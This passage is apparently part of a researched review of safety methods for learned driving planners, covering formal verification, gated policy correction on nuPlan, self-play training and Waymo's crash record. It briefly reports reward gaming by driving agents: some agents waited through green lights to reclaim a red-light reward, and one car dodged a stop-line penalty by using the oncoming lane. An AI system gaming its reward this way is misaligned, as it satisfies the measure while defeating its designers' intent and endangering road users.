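| 10 | 224 |
| 25 | 78 |
| 50 | 320 |

Retraining against one adversary made the network worse, presumably because it learned to counter that adversary's particular behavior. With 25 adversaries, collisions fell by 90%, and the network still had none in ordinary traffic. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that retraining against 50 worked less well because the total number of training drives was fixed, which left too few for each adversary.

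Without the penalty for changing its driving, a network retrained against one fixed adversary had no collisions, but it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car ahead.

### No crashes in 1,000 tests

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, show how much testing can miss even when it finds no failures. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to follow another car in highway-env, a widely used driving simulator. Each network chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

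Their proof covers drives of any length. They first used a theorem prover to establish which combinations of distance and speed always leave the car able to stop in time, even if the car ahead brakes fully. A program then searched all those combinations for any in which the network's choice could leave the car unable to stop in time. If there were none, the car would never hit the one ahead.

The program found 14,917 regions where the first network made unsafe choices. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had hardly ever needed to respond to an emergency stop.

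While training the second network, Prebet and colleagues gave other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead, but the program found 11,059 regions where its choices were unsafe. When they started the simulator from a sample state in each region and the car ahead braked, 8,713 runs ended in a crash. In 40 cases, even emergency braking would not have prevented the crash, which they traced to the simulator's coarse time steps. The network caused the great majority of the crashes.

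A car with a crash rate of about 0.3% could still complete 1,000 runs without crashing, and this estimate applies only to starting situations drawn in the same way. The random tests had evidently missed the situations that the program found. However, the number of regions does not show how often a car would enter one, so a failed proof attempt cannot replace an estimate of the crash rate.

A proof can also fail to apply to the software if the model it relies on differs from that software. In highway-env's default configuration, "brake" lowers the car's target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to the new target of 15. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting before their proof applied to the simulated car.

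### A correcting network with a guarantee

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) avoids the difficulty of proving a trained network safe by constructing a second, much simpler one. This correcting network receives the steering angle that the driving network proposes and, if necessary, moves it into a safe range. A barrier function defines that range for each direction in which the obstacle may lie. A program first proves that the range is never empty, then builds the correcting network from straight-line segments that stay inside it. The correcting network is not trained, so it has no approximation error of its own to discover.

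The guarantee covers a simplified car and one stationary, circular obstacle. In CARLA, with pedestrians standing on the road, a driving network trained without obstacles hit a pedestrian in 99.5% of 200 test drives, and in 0.5% with the correction. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the remaining collision to the difference between their simplified car and CARLA's.

The filter can only steer, and it does not account for the edge of the road. A network trained with it hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for one trained without it. With the filter switched off, the network trained with it also hit far more pedestrians, 44% against 8.5%, so it had come to rely on the filter's corrections, as the Munich agents did.

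### Larger networks, cameras and many road users

Checking even one decision of a network built from rectified linear units is NP-hard, which means the time required can grow exponentially in the worst case. Prebet and colleagues cut their second network to two layers of 16 neurons for this reason, and the search for unsafe regions still took 1.9 hours. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature tools check single decisions, so they miss errors that build up over a drive. Closed-loop verification still has no standard set of test problems.

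Some methods gain speed by accepting a small chance of error. In a comparison cited by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. A sampling method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The sampling method is useful for choosing new training situations, but it misses about a tenth of the unsafe inputs.

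Training can also make a network easier to verify. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) includes verification in training and reports proofs of safety over 80 steps for lane following and 50 for avoiding other vehicles, compared with 13 for the best earlier method. However, the proofs rely on a neural network to model the vehicle's motion, so errors in that network limit how well they apply to a real car.

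Camera input is a harder obstacle to verification. The Vanderbilt brake has two inputs, while a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, so verification takes more computation. Safety properties are also difficult to define for images, as *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out. "The obstacle is less than 30 metres away" is a simple inequality for a distance sensor, but no simple rule identifies the images in which it is true. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compresses images into a few variables and verifies the controller over ranges of those variables. The proof covers only images that the variables can represent, which may exclude images of unfamiliar objects.

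Other road users add inputs and possible movements that a proof must cover. The Vanderbilt brake faced one stationary vehicle. Prebet and colleagues proved their safety conditions for a single lane with one other car. When they checked a network that could detect up to three more cars ahead, they assumed that each was faster than the one behind it, which rules out the tail end of a traffic jam. Marzari and colleagues note that if the other vehicles also have learned policies, the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. They also describe verifying transformers, the type of network in FUSION, as an open problem, partly because a transformer's output is not made of flat pieces that a program could check one at a time.

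## Correcting a trained planner only where it would fail: a 2026 test on nuPlan

A planner too large to verify may still drive well most of the time, so a developer who finds situations where it crashes would like to correct those without making it worse elsewhere. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), Guan and Li of Tsinghua University leave the planner's weights unchanged and train a second network that adjusts the planner's output only where the planner would eventually crash and the car can still avoid the crash. They tested the method on nuPlan, which *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes as a simulator built on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

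### Feasible and recoverable states

Guan and Li call a state unsafe if the car has collided or left the drivable area. Among the other states, the *feasible set* contains those from which the original policy would keep the car safe forever. The *recoverable set* contains those remaining states from which some series of corrections would return the car safely to the feasible set in finite time.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. The car can brake at 8 m/s², but its planner never brakes harder than 4 m/s², so the planner needs 50 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the lorry, the state is feasible. At 40 metres, the planner would hit the lorry, but the state is recoverable because about 0.6 seconds of braking at 8 m/s² would slow the car enough for the planner to stop it in time. At 20 metres, a collision is already unavoidable.

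The recoverable set depends on the planner, because the aim is to return to states that this planner can handle. In a simple highway example, Guan and Li found states on a slip road where a different policy could have stayed safe, but no correction led back to the original policy's feasible set. The method does not try to correct the planner in these states.

To find the feasible set, the method starts with all safe states and removes any from which the planner's action leads to an unsafe state. It then removes any state from which the planner's action leads to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove.

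### A frozen planner and a gated correction

The edited policy is

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) · δ(s)

where π is the original planner, δ the learned correction and g a gate that is either 0 or 1. When the gate is closed (g = 0), the output is exactly that of the original planner.

To train the correction, Guan and Li score each state by how quickly the car can get back from it. The score G is 1 in the feasible set, 0 in an unsafe state and β^T if the car needs T steps to return, where β is slightly less than 1. They calculate it with a *recovery Bellman operator*:

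- (𝒯G)(s) = 1 if s is feasible
- (𝒯G)(s) = 0 if s is unsafe
- (𝒯G)(s) = β · max G(f(s, a)) otherwise

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, and the maximum runs over all actions. A state scores slightly less than the best state the car can reach from it in one step. With β = 0.99, states one step from the feasible set get 0.99, states two steps away get about 0.98, and states with no way back get 0. Each application of the operator shrinks the difference between any two candidate scores by at least the factor β, so repeating it always leads to the same solution, G*. Choosing the action with the highest G* then brings the car back by the fastest safe route.

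This calculation is possible for a small example but not for city traffic, so Guan and Li use neural networks on nuPlan. One network, F, estimates whether a state is feasible. They trained it on simulated drives, labelling every state 1 in drives without a failure and 0 up to the first failure in the others. Another network estimates G, and PPO trains the correction. The gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 makes rapid switching less likely.

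### Three short corrections at a red light

In one test scenario, the car approaches a red light at 7.7 metres per second while another car comes towards its path from the side and stops. The original planner keeps slowing down for the light. The other car then moves off, and the two collide after 14.1 seconds.

With editing, the gate opened from 9.0 to 9.9 seconds, from 11.4 to 12.3 and from 12.9 to 13.2. Each correction moved the planned path left and made the car speed up, so that it got past before the side car reached it. The original planner drove at all other times. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections and kept the timing of the others, the cars collided. Without the third, the car still got through, but the smallest gap fell from 53 to 45 centimetres.

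The test shows that about two seconds of correction can prevent a crash. But the car accelerated as it approached a red light, and the correction's training did not discourage this because it treated only collisions and leaving the road as unsafe.

The side car also followed its recorded path whatever the other car did. A real driver might have seen the other car continuing towards the junction and waited, and then the original planner would not have crashed. A real driver might also have reacted to the acceleration.

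### Results on 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li then compared the edited planner with one they had fine-tuned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which changed all the planner's weights. Both methods used the same training scenarios, all of which the original planner had failed. The totals in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Planner | Repaired, of 244 unsafe scenarios | Kept safe, of 1,464 safe scenarios | Unsafe in total |
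|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Edited | 117 (48.0%) | 1,451 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Fine-tuned | about 111 (45.5%) | 871 (59.5%) | about 726 |

Fine-tuning repaired almost as many failures as editing but caused nearly 600 new ones, so the planner ended up unsafe in 43% of scenarios instead of 14%. The fine-tuned planner's progress improved, but its scores for risk, comfort and compliance fell. In the originally safe scenarios, the edited planner's average driving scores changed by less than half a point out of 100.

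Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but the net reduction is 43% after counting the 13 scenarios that editing made unsafe. The net reduction would be smaller for a better planner, which has fewer failures to fix and more safe drives that editing could make unsafe. If the same rates held, editing would cause more failures than it prevented for a planner that fails in less than about 1.8% of scenarios. But the test set includes many rare and hazardous situations, so editing might make fewer drives unsafe in ordinary traffic.

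Guan and Li do not specify whether the other vehicles in these 1,708 scenarios reacted to the car. nuPlan can replay recorded traffic or control the other vehicles with the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. According to *CaRL* (2025), the recorded human drives score 93.5 out of 100 in replayed traffic but only 80.3 when the other vehicles use the IDM.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM with a learned traffic model that also changes lanes and gives way. On a set of hard scenarios, this change alone lowered the score of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed from 75 to 67 and raised that of the learned planner PlanTF from 60 to 73, reversing their order. The 48% repair rate could therefore also be quite different in another kind of traffic.

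### How training on some states changes others

The damage from fine-tuning comes from the network's shared weights. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call unintended changes in a network's output *churn*. When training corrects the Q-value of action a in state s, the Q-value of another action ā in another state s̄ changes by approximately

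α · ∇Q(s̄, ā)ᵀ ∇Q(s, a) · e

where α is the step size, e the error that training is correcting, and each gradient ∇Q lists how strongly a Q-value depends on each weight. The change is largest when both Q-values depend strongly on the same weights.

The same thing happens to a planner's output. Suppose a planner's acceleration is the sum of two weights, one that applies at every junction and one that applies only if a car is coming from the side. To make the planner accelerate 1 m/s² more when a car is coming from the side, gradient training raises each weight by 0.5. The planner now also accelerates 0.5 m/s² more at junctions where no car is coming from the side, including those where it should stop. If the training data contain no such junctions, training won't correct this.

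The effect can be large in a real network, which has millions of weights. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical deep Q-learning run on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states.

Other driving models have also lost skills this way, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *MindDrive* (2025), a model's success rate peaked at 55% after two rounds of reinforcement learning in simulation, then fell to 45% with more rounds. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports severe forgetting when reinforcement learning changes the whole planning part of a model.

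Freezing the original weights does not prevent the damage. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained two planners on seven new groups of recorded scenarios, one group after another. The planners learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but their weights were shared in the same way. One method changed all the weights. Another froze them and trained only *adapters*, small modules inserted into the network. A third also replayed stored examples from earlier groups. The table shows how many of 56 test scenarios each planner newly failed and newly passed in replayed traffic.

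| Training method | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters only | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Adapters degraded Diffusion Planner much more than full retraining did, because an adapter can change the output in every state. Guan and Li's correction is also a small trainable part attached to a frozen network, so it is the gate that protects their planner. Replay helped both planners, but every updated planner that Li and colleagues tested scored below its original on a larger set of 630 scenarios.

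Replay can work better when the new training examples are well chosen. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also changed a planner's shared weights, but they corrected only mistakes from which the car could still recover. For each mistake, they searched a fixed list of 4,096 possible paths for a better one. They trained the planner on these corrections while replaying earlier ones and some human driving. Over five rounds, its score on 272 hard nuPlan scenarios rose from 61 to 84. When they trained only on the newest corrections, the score reached 80 in the fourth round and fell to 76 in the fifth.

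Gong and colleagues trained and tested on the same scenarios, so these scores don't show how well the planner would do in new ones. They do suggest that Guan and Li chose a weak baseline. Their fine-tuned planner trained only on scenarios where the original had failed. Mixing in safe scenarios would probably have preserved more of its skills, though not as exactly as a closed gate does.

### What the theorem covers and what the gate does

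Guan and Li prove that the edited policy keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The theorem does not cover how often this condition holds. It also assumes that the gate uses the exact sets and that each state and action lead to only one next state.

In traffic, other drivers can make quite different moves from the same positions and speeds. The Munich lane-changing program covers all the moves it treats as possible, but F reflects only what happened in the simulated drives it was trained on.

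F and G are neural networks, so the part of the system meant to correct approximation error has approximation error of its own. The 1,464 scenarios that the original planner completed safely provide a measure of this error. The edited planner drives exactly as the original did until the gate first opens, so with exact sets and a repeatable simulation, the gate would never open in these scenarios unless the original was about to crash when the scenario ended. It opened in 5.81% of them, or about 85. In 13 of these false alarms, roughly one in seven, the car then collided or left the road.

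The gate opened in about 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. Editing repaired 117 of these, but the car still failed in the other 85. In the remaining 42, the gate stayed closed throughout because either F was too high or G was too low. Some of these failures may have been impossible to prevent, so not all of them count as network errors.

Several features of the training could cause such errors:

- F learned from drives of limited length. If a drive ended just before a crash, all its states received the label for "safe".
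- F uses the planner's own internal description of the scene as its input. If that description leaves out an unusual object, F has no information about it either.
- After a correction, the car may be in a state that the original planner would never have reached by itself. F has to decide there whether to hand back control, although it learned from the original planner's drives.

A related mismatch can affect other learned safety checks. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a network may learn to estimate safety from a cautious policy's actions, then have to evaluate a different policy's ordinary actions, which were rare or absent in its training data.

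The threshold for G also departs from the theory, in which the gate opens for any value above zero. A network rarely outputs exactly zero, so Guan and Li require at least 0.1. Discounting alone would lower the value of a ten-step recovery only to about 0.9, so an output of 0.1 means something closer to a one-in-ten chance of success. Such a correction is worth trying if the planner is about to crash, but not if F's warning is a false alarm.

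*FAITH* (2026), which trains a similar safety network, describes its output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. One way to allow for the error in such an estimate is to measure it on test drives and add a margin. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, the method behind the race-car monitor's adjustable allowance. It shrinks the learned safe set until, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a chosen share of the states in it are unsafe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the switch between a normal controller and a learned safe policy. Guan and Li's gate uses fixed thresholds for a similar decision.

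But this kind of margin is valid only if the test drives resemble those on which the system will be used. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that this condition can fail when the safety component changes how the vehicle drives, because the test drives may contain no recovery manoeuvres.

### Predicted violations as an input to the policy

A learned safety predictor can also inform a policy without switching anything on or off. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) trains a network to predict how many steps remain before the car crashes or leaves the road, up to 60 steps ahead. The network outputs a probability for each two-step interval, and the driving policy receives these probabilities along with its usual sensor data.

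The researchers added the predictor to five reinforcement learning algorithms that try to keep safety costs below a limit. Each policy trained on 5,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's public data or from nuPlan, and drove in the MetaDrive simulator, where other vehicles could react. The table shows the average cost over 1,000 new scenes from the same data set. Crashing or leaving the road adds 2 points to the cost at each step in which it occurs.

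| Algorithm | Waymo, without predictor | Waymo, with predictor | nuPlan, without predictor | nuPlan, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The predictor reduced costs for four of the five algorithms on Waymo's data and three on nuPlan's, but it more than doubled the nuPlan costs of the other two. Its effect on success rates, or how often the car reached its destination, was also mixed. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID's success rate rose from 52% to 71% although its cost more than doubled, while OnCRPO's success rate fell from 92% to 74%. Only P3O improved on both measures in both data sets.

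The predictor was most helpful when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated laser readings. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, but with the predictor it stayed below 3. The predictions apparently made the policy's actions less sensitive to small changes in its input.

A prediction used as an ordinary input can influence the action in every state. The policy may learn to give little weight to predictions that are often wrong, but a bad prediction in unfamiliar traffic can still change how the car drives, even where the policy would have been safe without it. With Guan and Li's gate, this harm can occur only when the gate is open, but the gate can open at the wrong time.

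## Training on far more traffic: self-play and driverless fleets

A gate or a safety predictor compensates for gaps in a planner's training. Developers can also try to close those gaps by training the network on so much varied traffic that it rarely has to extrapolate. The extra traffic would also give it more examples of rare events to learn from.

Recordings of human driving contain few crashes and near-misses, so this approach needs a simulator whose road users behave in many different ways. In *self-play*, those road users are copies of the learning agent. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding traffic drives better as the policy improves.

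### Apple's simulated traffic

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple in this way, without recorded human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. They estimated a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which would put the full run under $8,000.

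One network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. If they all behaved alike, the network would learn to handle only that behaviour, so the simulator varies their sizes, acceleration limits and reward weights. A driver with a low penalty for running red lights will often run them, and a few drivers may drive against traffic. For each road user it controls, the network receives that road user's settings but not the others', so it must handle behaviour it can't predict. The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

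Even so, most simulated driving is uneventful. On a clear road, the results of actions hardly differ from the critic's estimates, so PPO learns almost nothing from these samples. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded every sample where this difference was below 1% of its typical maximum, which removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the training speed. In a smaller experiment, a policy trained without this filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark. Extra kilometres alone would not have fixed the poor fit to rare events, because most of the added driving would have been uneventful too.

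Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars from the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion every car did so reliably. When road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, the cars needed the full trillion steps to succeed reliably. A developer who had stopped at 10 billion steps might have concluded that the method didn't work.

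### Scores and collisions in other simulators

The researchers then tested the policy in three other simulators without any further training. Higher scores are better, and 100 is the maximum.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | Gigaflow policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax, recorded Waymo scenes | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

Each earlier system had been designed for or trained on its own benchmark, so this result is good evidence that varied training carries over to new traffic. The CARLA roads were not entirely new to the policy, because Gigaflow's eight maps are stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's, but the nuPlan and Waymo maps come from real cities that were not in its training.

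On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other drivers running red lights. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They classified their own system's failures, but they published videos of them.

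In Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents (any collision or departure from the road), or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States.

We can learn little from the comparison about driving among people. For this test, the researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let each driver decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and gave every driver cautious settings. The result shows how well careful copies of one driver drive among each other. By contrast, the Waymax scenarios last eight seconds each, or about 98 hours in total, so five avoidable collisions amount to one every 20 hours. It is also hard to generalise from this figure, because erratic simulated drivers and perception errors contributed to those collisions. But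 the gap between 20 hours and 17.5 years shows how much a failure rate depends on the traffic used to measure it.

### A smaller attempt in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach at the University of Tartu, using a map of their own city. Their two networks, a transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets, were about a tenth the size of Apple's.

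| Policy | Training experience | CARLA score, Longest6 | Collisions on Waymax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 9,500 years | 92 | 0.43% |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 630 years | 18 | 4.32% |
| Tartu, transformer | 57 years | 23 | 2.20% |

The transformer had half as many collisions as the Deep Sets network on less than a tenth of the experience, so the amount of driving is not the only thing that matters. Variety in the simulated cars also matters. Early versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little, until the researchers randomly varied each simulated car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the variation in the network's input.

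Many of the remaining failures had causes other than approximation error. In 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined, the car avoided the stop line by driving through the oncoming lane. The line covered only the car's own lane, so the car received no penalty, and a network with perfect Q-values might have done the same. Most of the other violations occurred because CARLA defines running a red light differently than the training simulator does.

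Other failures look more like errors outside the training distribution. The car sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn although it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that it had never practised such turns because the training map had none. It had also learned to rely on others to cooperate. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, it and the oncoming car both braked, and then neither gave way.

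A human driver might not have given way either. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventions such policies learn as effective but "alien", and proposes adding a small amount of human driving data to the training. More self-play would not necessarily correct this, because it gives a policy no incentive to change a convention that works perfectly among its copies.

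It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play rather than from large amounts of varied simulation. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car in mixed traffic, even with twice as many training updates.

### Simple rewards and more samples

*CaRL*, a paper from the University of Tübingen, showed that the reward can determine whether more data helps. Many earlier agents earned separate rewards for things like speed, position and direction. One design rewarded a car for standing still at a red light, and some agents learned to wait through the green light to collect the reward again at the next red.

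The Tübingen team replaced these terms with one main reward:

r = RC · ∏ p − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit and lower if it doesn't. A collision ends the episode, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route, and T subtracts a further point. Progress on a route adds up to at most 100 points, so the agent can't earn more by waiting.

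They then increased the *mini-batch size*, the number of samples used for each weight update. Large mini-batches allow many simulators to run in parallel. The table shows average driving scores in CARLA.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate terms | 34 | 2 |
| Mainly route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the separate rewards, the larger mini-batch left the agent stuck in a policy where it often didn't drive at all. The simple reward let the researchers increase training from 10 million samples to 300 million, and the score rose from 31 to 64.

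A rule-based planner still scored 73, although it received information about upcoming scenarios that a real car would not have. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, the Tübingen agent scored 90.6 after 500 million samples, behind a rule-based planner at 92.1. Apple's policy scored 93.8 on the same benchmark after about 2,000 times as many samples. The two systems differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that further gains on ordinary traffic require far more training data.

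In CARLA, the agent mainly failed by missing motorway exits and by being in the way when another car ran a red light. It trained in the same towns and on the same seven types of dangerous scenario as the test used, so these scores don't show how it would handle a new type of scenario.

### Choosing harder recordings

Researchers at Waymo and Google had earlier combined recorded driving with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their policy maximised

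expected return + λ · log-probability of the recorded actions

The return penalised coming too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road, and λ set the weight of imitation. Recordings largely determine the policy's behaviour where they are plentiful, while the reward has more influence in unfamiliar states.

To find difficult scenes, they trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in a given scene. The next table covers policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes and gives the share of test scenes in which each policy collided or left the road. Progress is the distance the policy covered compared with the recorded driver's distance.

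| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the better imitation method, but it brought no improvement when measured across all scenes together. The combined policy also covered less distance, so some of the gain may come from slower driving.

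Training on fewer, harder scenes worked better than training on everything. The combined policy failed in 3.72% of the hardest tests when trained on all 6.4 million scenes, but in 2.59% when trained on 400,000 difficult ones. Using only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 scenes, was too selective and raised the failure rate to 3.61%.

Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined policy's failures. In 15 of them, another vehicle hit the car because that vehicle was following its recorded path and could not react. Even the difficult scenes came from what Waymo's cars had already encountered, so the study also doesn't test whether the policy could handle a kind of event absent from the recordings.

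### Waymo's driverless record

By 2026, Waymo was using simulated traffic that reacts to the car, partly for reinforcement learning. An AI "Critic" looks for bad driving in the millions of miles that the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo argues that developers can't find every unusual case on the road and that simulation lets them test some of the rarest events beforehand. A separate onboard system, described earlier, also checks each path. Waymo does not say how much each component contributes to safety.

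The fleet's overall record is good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and cautions that the result depends on the method.

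An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

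The advantage also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The fleet-wide average therefore depends on where the cars drive, and it may not hold in a new city or on faster roads.

### What a clean record can prove

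Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by 1,000 gives the 0.3% limit mentioned earlier for the car-following network that had no crashes in 1,000 runs. To support the Mobileye researchers' target of one accident in a billion drives, a developer would need 3 billion drives without an accident.

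The same rule applies to distance. A car would have to cover about 2.5 million kilometres without a police-reported crash to show that its crash rate is below the American average of one per 829,000 kilometres.

Waymo's cars have had crashes, so the rule doesn't apply to their record as a whole. With about 185 injury crashes, chance alone leaves the overall rate uncertain by only about ±14%. For rare situations, however, even 271 million miles is a small sample. The fleet has met a situation that arises once per million miles about 271 times, and a perfect record in it would limit the failure probability to 1.1%. It has probably met a situation that arises once per 100 million miles only about three times, and three successes would be compatible with a failure probability of 63%.

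The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations of interest. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a thousand passes through the same roadworks provide much less evidence than passes through a thousand different ones. Miles driven on dry roads, however many, give no bound for snow, and the old record counts for less if a software update changes how the cars behave.

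### Cars in closed lanes

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department said the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May.

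*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

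The incidents resemble the Ford researchers' example of a lane closed by concrete blocks, but public reports do not show whether reinforcement learning or function approximation caused any of them. The cars may have failed to recognise the cones or signs, relied on an outdated map or followed a badly written rule. Or a learned planner may have ranked the closed lane too highly.

The incidents show that a fleet can have a low rate of injury crashes and still repeat a dangerous mistake, because a car that enters a work zone without hurting anyone isn't counted in the injury statistics. Waymo had known about this type of situation for months, but its corrections had not been enough.

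### Whether more traffic would be enough

The best argument for scale is that a network doesn't need to have trained on the exact situation it faces. Apple's policy drove well in cities it hadn't trained on. No red light in training lasted longer than ten seconds, but the policy still waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks. If most unusual situations are new combinations of familiar vehicles, roads and movements, enough varied training may cover them well.

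Self-play also provides experience that recordings lack. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) contrasts it with imitation learning, which relies on a fixed and narrow set of demonstrations. A policy that is still learning gets into trouble constantly, so self-play gives it far more practice at recovering than recordings of human drivers could.

However, a simulator can only combine the elements its designers put in. Gigaflow represents other road users by their size, position, direction and speed. A construction worker waving a flag would look like any other pedestrian, and a patrol car holding back traffic would look like any other slow vehicle. The policy could drive another billion kilometres without learning what either signal means. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left out perception and worked entirely in simulation.

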